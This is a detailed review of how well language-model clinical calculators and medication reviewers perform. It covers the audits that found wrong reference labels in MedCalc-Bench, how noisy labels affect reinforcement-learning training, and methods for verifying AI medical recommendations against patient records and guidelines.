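Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, connected GPT-4o to eleven coded calculators, including CHA2DS2-VASc and the PCE. On simulated requests in full sentences, the chatbot gave no wrong results, while GPT-4o alone gave wrong results on 16.8% of queries. On requests in medical shorthand, such as "HTN" for hypertension, GPT-4o alone was wrong on 18.0% and the chatbot on 2.4%. The chatbot's errors all involved the Wells score for clots in the lungs and came from wrong inputs supplied by the model rather than wrong arithmetic. The chatbot puts asterisks around calculator output so that readers can distinguish it from text the model wrote. It can also report which version of a calculator it used.

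MedRaC, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, works with existing models and needs no extra training. It finds the formula in a library and adds it to the prompt, then has the model write Python code for a computer to run. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 64.68% with both parts, 53.09% without the code and 25.64% without the formula library. (Zhong and colleagues attribute the 64.68% to another model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the separate results for points scores and equations match GPT-4o-mini.)

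The next table counts the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on the same 940 questions. One answer can contain several errors.

| Type of error | Neither part | Formula library only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Misinterpreted clinical finding | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

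The library removed most of the formula errors, and the code removed most of the arithmetic errors. Neither did much to stop the model from misreading the note, and with code alone the model took more wrong values from the note than it did with neither.

How much the code appears to help depends on which model marks the answers. Among answers with the right formula and inputs, DeepSeek-R1 marked the calculation correct 97.8% of the time with code and 76.5% without. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the figures were 99.0% and 96.4%.

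### Why points scores gained less than equations

Accuracy rose more for equations than for points scores in every model that Wang and colleagues tested with MedRaC. The table compares MedRaC with simply asking the model to reason step by step.

| Model | Points scores | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% to 31.3% | 8.3% to 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.9% to 50.4% | 34.6% to 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.6% to 50.4% | 43.4% to 78.4% |
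| GPT-4o | 43.1% to 51.0% | 43.9% to 64.4% |

Adding up points is easy, so using code corrects few arithmetic errors. The hard part is deciding whether a finding earns a point. If a note mentions "trace ascites", a very small amount of fluid in the abdomen, a model may wrongly conclude that the patient has none, and the code will then add up the wrong points. Leng and colleagues' model didn't have to recall the scoring rules, which were in its prompt, but it still got only 43.2% of point-based scores right, compared with 83.6% of equations.

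Points scores also tend to need more inputs. In MedCalc-Bench, those for risk need 11.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the laboratory equations. If a model got each input right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right 81% of the time with four inputs and 57% of the time with eleven.

The stronger models computed points scores more accurately with a worked example than with MedRaC. GPT-4o got 62.2% of points scores right when its prompt included one solved case for the same score, compared with 51.0% with MedRaC. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solved case shows how to translate findings in a note into points, which a list of rules doesn't. A library of points scores should therefore include definitions and examples of what counts. For CHA2DS2-VASc, it should specify whether an old pulmonary embolism counts for two points, because the 2010 and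 European definitions differ on this.

### Calculators written by a model

With MedRaC, the model writes new code for each patient, so it can make a mistake in one case and not in the next. Zhong and colleagues have GPT-5.5 write the code for each calculator once, then reuse it. GPT-5.5 gathers the rule from websites such as MDCalc, lists the required inputs with their permitted units and values, and writes the code. The system runs the code on eight solved cases and reports any failures to GPT-5.5, which has up to four rounds to fix them. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to find the inputs in each patient's note. A hospital could run this smaller model on its own computers if patient notes must stay on site.

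They tested the contribution of each part by removing or replacing it.

| Version of the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.73% |
| Small model without the special training | 83.73% |
| No list of inputs and no solved examples in the prompt | 79.18% |
| Calculators written without looking up the rule or repairing the code | 73.27% |
| Trained small model alone, without calculators | 69.46% |

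Even with correct inputs, the finished calculators were right only 94.91% of the time. The full system got 146 of the 1,100 questions wrong. In 80 of these, the small model had extracted at least one wrong input. It got 97.47% of individual inputs right, but the average calculator needs six, and one wrong input can make the result wrong. In the other 66 questions, the inputs were right but the calculator's output was wrong, sometimes only because of rounding or format.

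Zhong and colleagues' example of an extraction error is debatable. The patient is a 47-year-old man in an emergency department who has diabetes and hypertension and takes atorvastatin. The HEART score gives one point for one or two cardiovascular risk factors and two points for three or more. The reference label counts high cholesterol as a third factor because he takes a statin, so the total is 5. The small model didn't count high cholesterol, so the system gave 4. But the US guideline recommends a statin for someone his age with diabetes whatever their cholesterol, so the prescription alone doesn't show that his was high. A verifier should mark the item as uncertain and look for a laboratory result.

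In their example of a calculator error, the task was to find the dose of dexamethasone equivalent to 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. The calculator's code searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found a match, and converted the dose as if the drug were cortisone, a weaker steroid. It returned 4.89 mg instead of about 6 mg. Like the faulty code map in SystmOne, this error would affect every patient on the same drug, and a verifier who used the same calculator would confirm the wrong dose.

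Eight solved cases are too few to catch such errors reliably, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. A tester can check a points score much more thoroughly. CHA2DS2-VASc, for example, has five conditions that are present or absent, two sexes and three age bands, which makes 192 combinations. A program can quickly compare the calculator with a hand-checked table for all of them, then test the ages on either side of 65 and 75. Such testing is worthwhile for any calculator that a model wrote. Jin and colleagues checked 100 of the calculators that GPT-4 had written for AgentMD from the abstracts of medical papers, and 42 of 500 results disagreed with manual calculation.

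Zhong and colleagues tested their system only on new notes for the same 55 calculators, so its accuracy with unfamiliar scores is unknown.

### What a checkable answer contains

A verifier doesn't have to trust the model or its code if the answer includes enough detail to repeat the calculation. The answer should give the score's full name and version, the computed result, and every input with its value, unit, date and place in the record. For the 60-year-old man in the PREVENT example, an adequate answer would be "PREVENT, base version, ten-year ASCVD risk: 5.1%", followed by this table, in which the dates and sources are invented.

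| Input | Value used | Place in the record | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 60, male | Registration details | 10 November 2026 |
| Total cholesterol | 210 mg/dL (5.43 mmol/L) | Laboratory report | 3 November 2026 |
| HDL cholesterol | 45 mg/dL (1.16 mmol/L) | Laboratory report | 3 November 2026 |
| Systolic pressure | 134 mmHg | Clinic note, "BP 134/82, seated" | 10 November 2026 |
| eGFR | 86, from creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL by the 2021 formula | Laboratory report | 3 November 2026 |
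| Diabetes | No | Problem list; fasting glucose 92 mg/dL | 3 November 2026 |
| Smoking | No | Clinic note, "never smoked" | 10 November 2026 |
| Blood pressure drug or statin | Neither | Medication list | 10 November 2026 |

The units let a verifier catch a creatinine in µmol/L that the model has entered as mg/dL, a mistake Wang and colleagues list. The dates show whether the model used an old result when a newer one was available. A "no" needs a source as much as a "yes" does, as the QRISK2 fault showed. For a points score, the table should list the items that scored zero as well as those that earned points, and briefly explain any finding the model had to interpret, such as "counted as hypertension because he takes amlodipine for it".

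If the model's answer quotes the record word for word, a program can confirm that the quotation appears there. A person or a second model still has to check that the first model interpreted it correctly. For example, "stroke at 60" may refer to the patient's mother, and "diabetes" may come from a sentence that rules it out.

The model's full chain of reasoning is less useful. Leng and colleagues cite research showing that the explanation a model writes may have little to do with how it reached its answer. A verifier who has the inputs can recompute the score without that explanation, and will learn more from the passages the model cited.

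Checking every input takes time, and one score in MedCalc-Bench has 31 of them. The verifier can start with the inputs that could change the advice. If a man has a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 5, no single wrong item can change the advice under the US guideline, because no item is worth more than two points and the guideline recommends treatment at a score of 2 or more. If his score is 1, one missed condition would change the advice.

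## When the reference answers are wrong: the audits of MedCalc-Bench

A system that scores 87% on MedCalc-Bench has matched the benchmark's reference labels 87% of the time. When a label is wrong, a system loses a mark for calculating correctly and gains one for repeating the mistake. Khandekar and colleagues describe the original test set as manually reviewed, but two audits have since found many errors in both the labels and the code that calculated them.

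### How the Stanford audit worked

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, examined all 1,047 test questions in the original release. The team, based at Stanford University, first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Physicians' time was scarce, so the researchers used a language model to find doubtful labels and asked physicians to examine only some of those. They worked in three phases:

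1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, read each note and question together with the original label and the inputs behind it, and judged whether the label was sound.
2. In a separate set-up, the same model saw only the note and the question. It calculated the answer afresh, using web search and Python code, or answered "unknown".
3. Three physicians, all co-authors, calculated answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels disagreed.

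Hiding the old label during the recalculation kept it from influencing the new answer. In both automated phases, the researchers ran the model five times on each question. They flagged an original label if the model rejected it in at least four runs. They accepted a new label if four runs produced it, or if three did and another came close, and otherwise set the question aside.

### How many labels were wrong

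In the first phase, the model flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. One physician picked seven flagged labels from his own field and agreed with the model's objection to each. He did not review any labels the model had not flagged, so his check can't show how many errors it missed.

The recalculation produced new labels for 887 questions. On 220 of these, the old label differed from the new one by more than the benchmark's 5% margin, and the model classified another 66 as having no valid answer. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum, because the 160 questions they set aside are probably hard ones on which the old labels are unreliable too. But some of the new labels are wrong, which inflates the estimate.

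The physicians' answers matched the new labels on 37 of the 50 questions (74%) and the old labels on 10 (20%). The researchers chose these questions because the labels disagreed strongly, so the 20% is not the accuracy of the benchmark as a whole. If the old labels were right on 20% of all 286 disputed questions and on every other question in the test set, they would be right on about 818 of the 1,047 questions, or 78%.

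Ye and colleagues similarly estimate that the average relative error across the test set is at least 19.8% for the old labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. The 9.3% limit is uncertain because it assumes that the old and new labels are within 5% of each other on all 761 undisputed questions, but 160 of those have no accepted new label.

The test of agreement was also lenient for point-based scores. If the physician's total was below 20, a label within one point of it counted as agreeing, although the benchmark requires an exact match. A CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 would count as agreeing with a score of 2, even though that one point can change the advice about an anticoagulant. The share of new labels accurate enough for a treatment decision may therefore be lower than 74%.

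### What the errors looked like

One label was wrong because GPT-4 misread the note. The question asked for the albumin-corrected anion gap of a 58-year-old man with diabetes who arrived at hospital with dangerously acidic blood. The anion gap is calculated from blood salts and rises when certain acids build up. His was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. GPT-4 took his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for his albumin, although no patient could have an albumin level that high. This made the correction 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75 and the label −2.75. The label should have been "unknown" because the note gives no albumin level.

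Another error was in the benchmark's code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by adding points for eye opening, speech and movement. The code counted one of these values twice, so the total was too high. Since a higher total means a more alert patient, this error makes patients look less ill than they are.

Some questions made no medical sense. In one, a 55-year-old woman with a liver tumour had a blood glucose of 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and the question asked for her sodium corrected for high glucose. The label was 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.4. The arithmetic is right, but the correction applies only when glucose is high. The formula was used outside its scope, as when PREVENT is calculated for a man who already has heart disease.

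Other questions had more than one defensible answer. Many notes follow a patient over weeks or months, and the physicians said the question rarely specified when to calculate the score. The rules for a calculation can also change. To compare doses of different opioids, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older US guidance, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while under current guidance they multiply them by 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg is equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some states still appear to use the old rule.

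### Errors in the calculators' code

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared the code of all 55 calculators with published sources and listed more than 20 errors. The table gives five of them.

| Score | Error in the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charlson index (burden of long-term illness) | Name of an input misspelt as "liver_diease" | No points for liver disease |
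| APACHE II (severity of illness in intensive care) | Two different names for one input | No points for chronic organ failure or weak immunity |
| Glasgow-Blatchford (bleeding in the upper gut) | Wrong boundary for blood urea nitrogen | 4 points instead of 6 at exactly 70 mg/dL |
| CKD-EPI 2021 (kidney function) | 0.7 instead of 0.9 in the formula for men | Kidney function too low |
| Child-Pugh (severity of liver disease) | Two digits swapped in the molecular weight of bilirubin | Unit conversion wrong by about 6% |

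The code looked up liver disease under the misspelt name, found nothing, and left out the points for every patient who had the disease, without showing an error message. The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne failed in the same way when its map lacked a code.

The kidney error could change a treatment decision. For a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, the correct formula gives an eGFR of 77, but using 0.7 in place of 0.9 throughout gives 57. An eGFR of 57, if it persisted, would qualify him for a statin without a risk score.

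Some changes on the list are not clearly corrections. CURB-65, a points score for pneumonia, gives a point for raised blood urea nitrogen, and Krohn-Grimberghe moved the cut-off from "more than 19 mg/dL" to "more than 20". The score's original cut-off is a urea level of 7 mmol/L, which equals 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient at exactly 20 should get the point but doesn't under the changed rule. Krohn-Grimberghe also replaced MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with its successor MELD 3.0, which gives the wrong label if the question asks for MELD-Na.

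### Supplying the formula

Doctors don't memorise formulas like these, and Krohn-Grimberghe argues that a test of clinical skill shouldn't require models to do so. On 1,100 questions, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 51.9% without the calculator's specification in the prompt and 81.5% with it. Detailed instructions on how to read the note and work through the calculation added only another half a percentage point.

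The effect of the formula is uncertain. GLM-4.6V could run Python code and may have done so unprompted, which would have raised its starting score. The score of a newer version, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%, but on only 275 questions. The specifications also came from the benchmark's code. Where that code was wrong and the label had not been corrected, a model could earn a mark by following the wrong rule. Even so, a handful of faulty calculators cannot explain a gain of about 30 points, and the gain fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a formula library removed most formula errors.

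A formula doesn't specify which of a patient's measurements to use. One note describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic in July and 2.0 in an emergency department six days later. His creatinine clearance is 61 mL/min with the clinic value and 30 with the later one. Krohn-Grimberghe says the model is wrong to use the clinic value, because the benchmark expects values from the first emergency visit or hospital admission. Under Ye and colleagues' approach, a question that doesn't specify the date may have two defensible answers. A doctor choosing a drug dose on the day of the emergency visit would need the later value.

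### When labels become rewards

Developers also use labels like these to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a question, a program compares the answer with the label, and training makes answers that match more likely. Nobody has to judge the reasoning, so the method suits mathematics, programming and medical scores. But if the label is wrong, the program rewards the wrong answer instead of the correct one.

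Ye and colleagues used a common version of this method. The model writes eight answers to each question, and each answer earns

reward = 0.1 × (format is readable) + 0.9 × (answer matches the label),

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program then subtracts the average reward of the eight answers. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

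Suppose a training question has the same fault as the anion gap question, so its label is −2.75. Two of the eight answers repeat the haemoglobin mistake and earn 1.0 each, while the other six are "unknown" and earn 0.1 each. The average is 0.325, so the mistaken answers get +0.675 and the correct ones −0.225. With the label corrected to "unknown", the average is 0.775, so the correct answers get +0.225 and the mistaken ones −0.675. If none of the eight answers repeats the mistake, they all earn the same and the wrong label has no effect. Wrong labels are most harmful when they contain mistakes the model already tends to make, which is more likely if another language model helped produce the labels.

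#### Generating the questions by program

*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a training environment, MedCalc-Env, that avoids the problem of misread notes. A program picks one of 709 formulas and points scores, draws random values for the inputs and calculates the answer from them. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the calculated one and 0 otherwise. The paper describes a 1% margin for formulas, but the code it prints requires an exact match.

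After training on about 10,000 such cases, the model Qwen2.5-32B improved from 25.4% to 40.8% on the researchers' own test, MedCalc-Eval, but fell from 21.5% to 20.0% on MedCalc-Bench. The paper's text nevertheless claims record results on both. The generated cases list the inputs in short phrases, so a model can learn formulas from them but gets little practice finding values in a long note. They are also in Chinese, while MedCalc-Bench is in English.

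If a formula used to generate labels is wrong, every label based on it will be wrong. Randomly generated patient values can also be impossible. One case gives a patient's sodium as 1,793.74 mEq/L, when a normal level is about 140. The trained model used this value to calculate the concentration of her blood without comment. A good clinical system should flag such a value, but this reward doesn't train a model to do so.

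#### Two copies of one model

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, with the same settings and in the same order. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones.

| Test | Before training | Original labels | Recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions scored by physicians | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
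| 887 questions with new labels | Not given | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Even the faulty labels improved the model, but by less than half as much on the physicians' questions. The two copies differed only in their labels, so the labels caused the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain. On 50 questions, 13.5 points is about seven answers. The published confidence intervals are only about three points wide because they reflect variation between saved versions of each model late in training and leave out the uncertainty from using so few questions. The two sets of labels also disagreed most on these questions, so these questions show the effect at its largest. On the 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, but the labels used for marking came from the same process as one copy's training labels.

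Part of that gap may come from learning when to answer "unknown", which is useful but different from calculating more accurately. Every original label was a number or a date, so the copy trained on them never earned the main reward for answering "unknown". But "unknown" was the correct answer to 66 of the 887 test questions, or 7.4%. If one copy got all of these right and the other none, these questions would account for most of the 8.7-point gap.

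The advantage was small on other tests, ranging from 0.2 to 1.9 points on two later releases of MedCalc-Bench and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

#### How much error training can tolerate

Earlier studies had suggested that this kind of training works almost as well with wrong labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a set of mathematics problems whose labels were all supposed to be wrong, and found that at least 16% of the labels were right. They removed these problems and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than that of a model trained on correct labels, and about the same as that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

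Smaller shares of wrong labels did less harm. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and a little over 3 points on one test when half were. In a separate experiment on writing database queries, the researchers corrected 62% of 600 labels written by people, and training on the original labels instead of the corrected ones lowered scores by 5 to 12 points. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) asks whether there is a level of error beyond which training fails, especially when models supply the labels. When the labels were random numbers, Zhu and Kang's model ended up worse than before training.

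Going by the mathematics results, a benchmark with about a quarter of its labels wrong should lower a model's score by perhaps two or three points. The loss in the medical experiment was much larger, at 8.7 points. The "unknown" answers may explain some of the excess. Another possible reason is that errors in medical labels follow patterns a model can learn, such as a missing rule that affects every patient with liver disease.

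### How far to trust the auditors

Running a model five times protects against random errors. If a model misreads a note one time in five, and each run is independent, the chance that at least four of five runs misread it is 0.7%. But as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a model that misunderstands a scoring rule may give the same wrong answer in all five runs, and the vote will then make that answer look reliable. Every new label on the physicians' 50 questions had passed the vote, yet 13 disagreed with the physician.

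The two similar error rates, 26.6% and 27.3%, are also weaker support than they seem. The same model produced both, so a systematic error in its judgments would affect both, and similar totals don't show that it flagged the same questions.

The physicians' answers also have limits, because a single physician's answer determined each label and all three physicians co-wrote the study. Wang and colleagues' experts sometimes took different values from the same note, so a second physician would probably have changed some of the 50 answers. An earlier clinical review, which Wang and colleagues used to clean the benchmark, removed about 10% of the questions and kept the labels of the rest. The gap between 10% and 27% shows how much the count depends on the reviewers and their definition of an error.

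Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone over four weekends and relied heavily on AI. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared the formulas with medical sources and wrote the corrections and tests. GPT-5.2 also attempted the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the formula and detailed instructions, and failed on 58. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of these failures to faulty labels or code and 10 to ambiguous questions, a decision informed by GPT-5.2's own assessment of whether it or the benchmark was at fault.

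These weaknesses matter less for the misspelt name and the haemoglobin mistake, which anyone can confirm by reading a line of code or the note. They matter more for the claim that 27.3% of labels are wrong, which is harder to confirm because it rests on a model's reading of hundreds of notes. The evidence is strong that the original benchmark has many wrong labels, but the exact share is still uncertain.

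### What a second calculation can show

When two calculations of the same score disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the question has more than one answer, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A verifier whose score differs from an AI's or from a published answer key should compare the inputs, then the version of the rule, then the arithmetic, without assuming that either score is right.

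Two calculations can agree because they share a fault, as the QRISK2 case showed. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are correct when they have little in common, for example when one comes from code and the other from a physician working by hand from the original publication.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for calculations in medical physics, combines several checks. A second program, written from the same specification, recalculates the reference answers. The developers also put deliberate faults into code to see whether the checks catch them (mutation analysis), and compare results with worked examples from four of the official documents behind the formulas. The worked examples are especially useful because two programs written from one specification will share any mistake in it. No independent expert had reviewed the benchmark when the paper appeared in November 2026,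 and its next version corrects one group of questions.

For a calculator in clinical use, these checks cost little compared with a physician's time. Testing values around each cut-off would have exposed the Glasgow-Blatchford error. Physicians can then concentrate on cases where the calculations disagree, as in the Stanford audit, but should also review a random sample of those where they agree, to find mistakes that both calculations share.

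### The corrected releases

Khandekar's group began replacing the original data in November 2025, with versions 1.1 and 1.2. In December it started a separate release called MedCalc-Bench Verified. Ye and colleagues welcome the corrections but complain that the release notes don't explain how the group chose or checked the new labels. They estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations.

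A model's score depends heavily on the release used. Ye and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same prompt and tools on both the original, where it scored 62.6%, and version 1.2, where it scored 80.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 50.7% and 65.3%. Better labels probably explain much of the increase, but the new questions may also be easier. In January 2026, Anthropic had published figures of 54.4% and 47.9% for the two models without naming the release. The researchers infer that it used the original, which would mean that wrong labels made its models look worse than they were.

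Labels in the "Verified" release can still be wrong. The 19 failures that Krohn-Grimberghe attributes to faulty labels or code came from an early version of that release, and ten of them were APACHE II questions. The later version that Zhong and colleagues used, 1.0.7, still includes the debatable HEART score label based on a statin prescription.

A citation may not identify the release either. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, cites the 2024 paper for MedCalc-Bench but describes 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator, whereas the original had 1,047. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know the version number, the number of questions, and whether "unknown" could count as a correct answer.

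## AI recommendations checked against patient records and guidelines

Anyone can check a benchmark's label for a risk score against the published formula, but no formula gives the right answer for a whole treatment recommendation. Researchers who test a recommendation therefore usually ask a clinician to judge it, and the clinician can also be wrong.

### A medication review on NHS records

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model, gpt-oss-120b, on the records of real patients in north-west England. OpenAI released the model in August 2025. It read each patient's coded history of diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, listed any problems with the medication and proposed what to do about them. It could not read doctors' free-text notes or look anything up.

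An experienced clinician then judged the output for 277 patients. The researchers had chosen about a third of them because their records matched a known type of prescribing error.

| Clinician's verdict | Patients | What the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that needed action | 206 | Flagged all 206, identified every problem correctly in 121, and also proposed the right action in 71 |
| No such problem | 71 | Flagged nothing in 59 |

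The model flagged that something was wrong for every patient who had a problem, but its full output was correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), and for about a third of those with a problem.

Even the 100% is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before reaching a verdict. To estimate how much this mattered, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. It again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had originally flagged, but left only 62.9% of the others unflagged. At those rates, the clinician's verdict on whether there was a problem would match a new run for 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw.

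The researchers found 178 failures and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Restarting a statin and three other drugs that a very frail woman of 80 had stopped |
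| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Treating ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as an accidental duplicate, when the intended dose was 3.75 mg |
| Factual error | 25 | Describing a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Right aim, unsafe route | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

Failures to apply knowledge in context outnumber factual errors by 153 to 25. A drug database would help with many of the factual errors, but not with the case of the frail 80-year-old woman who had coronary heart disease. Guidelines recommend a statin for her diagnosis, so a verifier who compared the advice with a guideline would probably approve it.

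The researchers' instructions may have caused some of the failures. They told the model to propose a specific action and said that a referral to a specialist didn't count unless it stated what needed to happen, which encourages a model to act on incomplete information. But they also explained that doctors often combine two strengths of a tablet, and the model still mistook such pairs for errors.

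A clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would cause no harm or mild harm if a doctor followed the advice without checking it, and classed one failure as potentially severe.

A doctor can have good reason not to act even when a program correctly finds that a patient matches a prescribing rule. The researchers also looked at 73 patients whose records matched one of eight published rules, such as one that flags beta-blockers in people with asthma. The clinician agreed that the flagged problem needed action in only 51 of them. The clinician agreed in all 9 cases involving anti-inflammatory painkillers in people with a stomach ulcer, but in only 5 of 10 involving missing liver tests in people on methotrexate.

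Following a guideline can reinforce a mistake in treatment. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe a published case of an 87-year-old woman with swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. She was taking furosemide to treat it, and the furosemide was lowering her potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and research, proposed more furosemide. Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to support their argument, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

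### A reviewer who applied the wrong cut-off

One of the 25 factual errors attributed to the model in the NHS study may be the reviewer's mistake. The patient was a woman with ischaemic heart disease (narrowed arteries supplying the heart) and persistently high blood pressure who was not taking a statin. Her record also included a QRISK2 score of 7.8%. The model proposed atorvastatin 20 mg for established cardiovascular disease. The reviewer marked this as wrong because the threshold for a statin is a ten-year risk above 10%.

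The comparison is correct, since 7.8 is less than 10. But NICE's 10% cut-off applies to people without cardiovascular disease. If the woman had heart disease, the cut-off didn't apply to her, so her score was no reason to withhold a statin. The dose is a separate question, because NICE recommends 20 mg for people without cardiovascular disease.

A verifier should first confirm the diagnosis, because people with heart disease shouldn't normally need a QRISK2 score. The patient may have developed the disease after a doctor calculated her score, or someone may have entered the wrong code. The dates of the two entries, together with a hospital letter or a scan, would usually show which happened. If the code is wrong, the model's reason for recommending the statin is wrong too. Even then, the reviewer's objection is too strong, because NICE tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because the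 score is below 10%.

In another case, the reviewer criticised the model for recommending the anticoagulant apixaban to a frail 83-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation before anyone had calculated a HAS-BLED score. But under the European guideline, doctors should not use HAS-BLED to decide whether to start the drug. The reviewer also said to discuss the risks with the patient first, which is good advice.

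Two doubtful objections hardly affect the totals of a study with 178 failures, but they matter if someone uses the reviewer's verdicts as reference labels. A model trained on the first objection would learn to withhold statins from people with heart disease.

Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians rely more on written guidance when they grade AI answers than when they treat patients. In one benchmark, they traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria about clinical facts and decisions to a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual care, agreement with guidelines was only 55% to 60%. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

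### When the cited guideline excludes the patient

An AI can also cite a guideline that doesn't apply to the patient. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents MedGuard, a family of language models trained to label another system's medical answer "safe" or "unsafe" and explain why. In one of the report's examples, an answer recommends a statin for a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cites the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendation excludes people with an LDL above 190.

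MedGuard labels this answer "unsafe", but its developers point out that the error is in the stated basis for the treatment and that a statin may still be appropriate. The 2026 US guideline recommends one at that LDL level without requiring a risk score. A doctor who saw only "unsafe" might withhold a drug the patient needs. The label is also ambiguous because MedGuard uses it both for definite errors and for cases where missing information leaves a safety concern unresolved. A more useful verdict would be "the cited recommendation does not cover this patient, but another guideline supports the treatment".

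In a second example, an answer gives the wrong MELD score for liver disease, and the verifier can find the error by recalculating the score from the patient's values. Recalculation would not help with the statin answer, because the LDL value is correct and the recommendation exists. The verifier has to check whether the patient falls within the recommendation's limits. For LDL, a program could do this by comparing two numbers if someone had stored the limits with the rule.

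MedGuard's developers generated 18,000 training cases from patient records and medical formulas to teach it to check numbers. Some cases contained a wrong formula, a misread value, a unit error or an arithmetic error, and others lacked information the formula needed. The developers trained the model either to give a result with its working or to explain why it could not calculate one.

MedGuard checks sources by searching a fixed collection of medical texts. After each search, it either searches again or gives a verdict, depending on what it found. Training rewarded correct verdicts and gave a small bonus for searching, but did not directly score how well the model interpreted the evidence.

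The table compares MedGuard's accuracy with that of the Qwen3.5 models it was built from. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model size | Number test, before | Number test, after | Source test, before | Source test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 83.0% | 60.3% | 73.9% |
| 9 billion | 65.0% | 80.3% | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| 27 billion | 73.5% | 77.3% | 65.7% | 77.8% |

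Neither test closely matches the two examples. The number test has 800 cases, half of which lack the information needed for a reliable calculation. It measures whether the model can distinguish these cases from the rest, so it doesn't show how often MedGuard would catch a wrong MELD score. The best specialist model trained only to check numbers caught 94.0% of the problem cases, but only 75.5% of its warnings were right, which means it raised about 122 false alarms among the 400 sound cases.

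The source test checks whether an answer to a medical question contains a serious error, or whether every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong. It doesn't check whether a guideline covers a particular patient. Another test in the report comes closer by checking whether a drug is unsuitable for a patient because of a condition described in a consultation. On that test, the largest MedGuard model scored 63.1 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, scored 66.7.

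The largest trained model cited only texts that it had retrieved, but three other language models, acting as judges, rated the evidence as adequate support for its verdict in only 64% to 75% of cases. A program that checks whether a citation is genuine would miss most of these failures.

### Rating each step against a guideline

Another approach is to compare each step of an AI's work with a guideline. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, built a verifier called GLEAN that does this for diagnoses. A language model acting as judge reads a relevant guideline and gives each step a rating *s*, its probability that the step agrees with the guideline. In its simplest form, GLEAN then adds up the ratings on a logarithmic scale:

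total = sum of ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

A rating of 0.5 adds nothing to the total, 0.9 adds 2.2, and 0.1 subtracts 2.2. GLEAN then uses a formula fitted to cases with known answers to convert the total into a probability that the final diagnosis is correct. If the result is uncertain, it checks more guidelines and considers other diagnoses.

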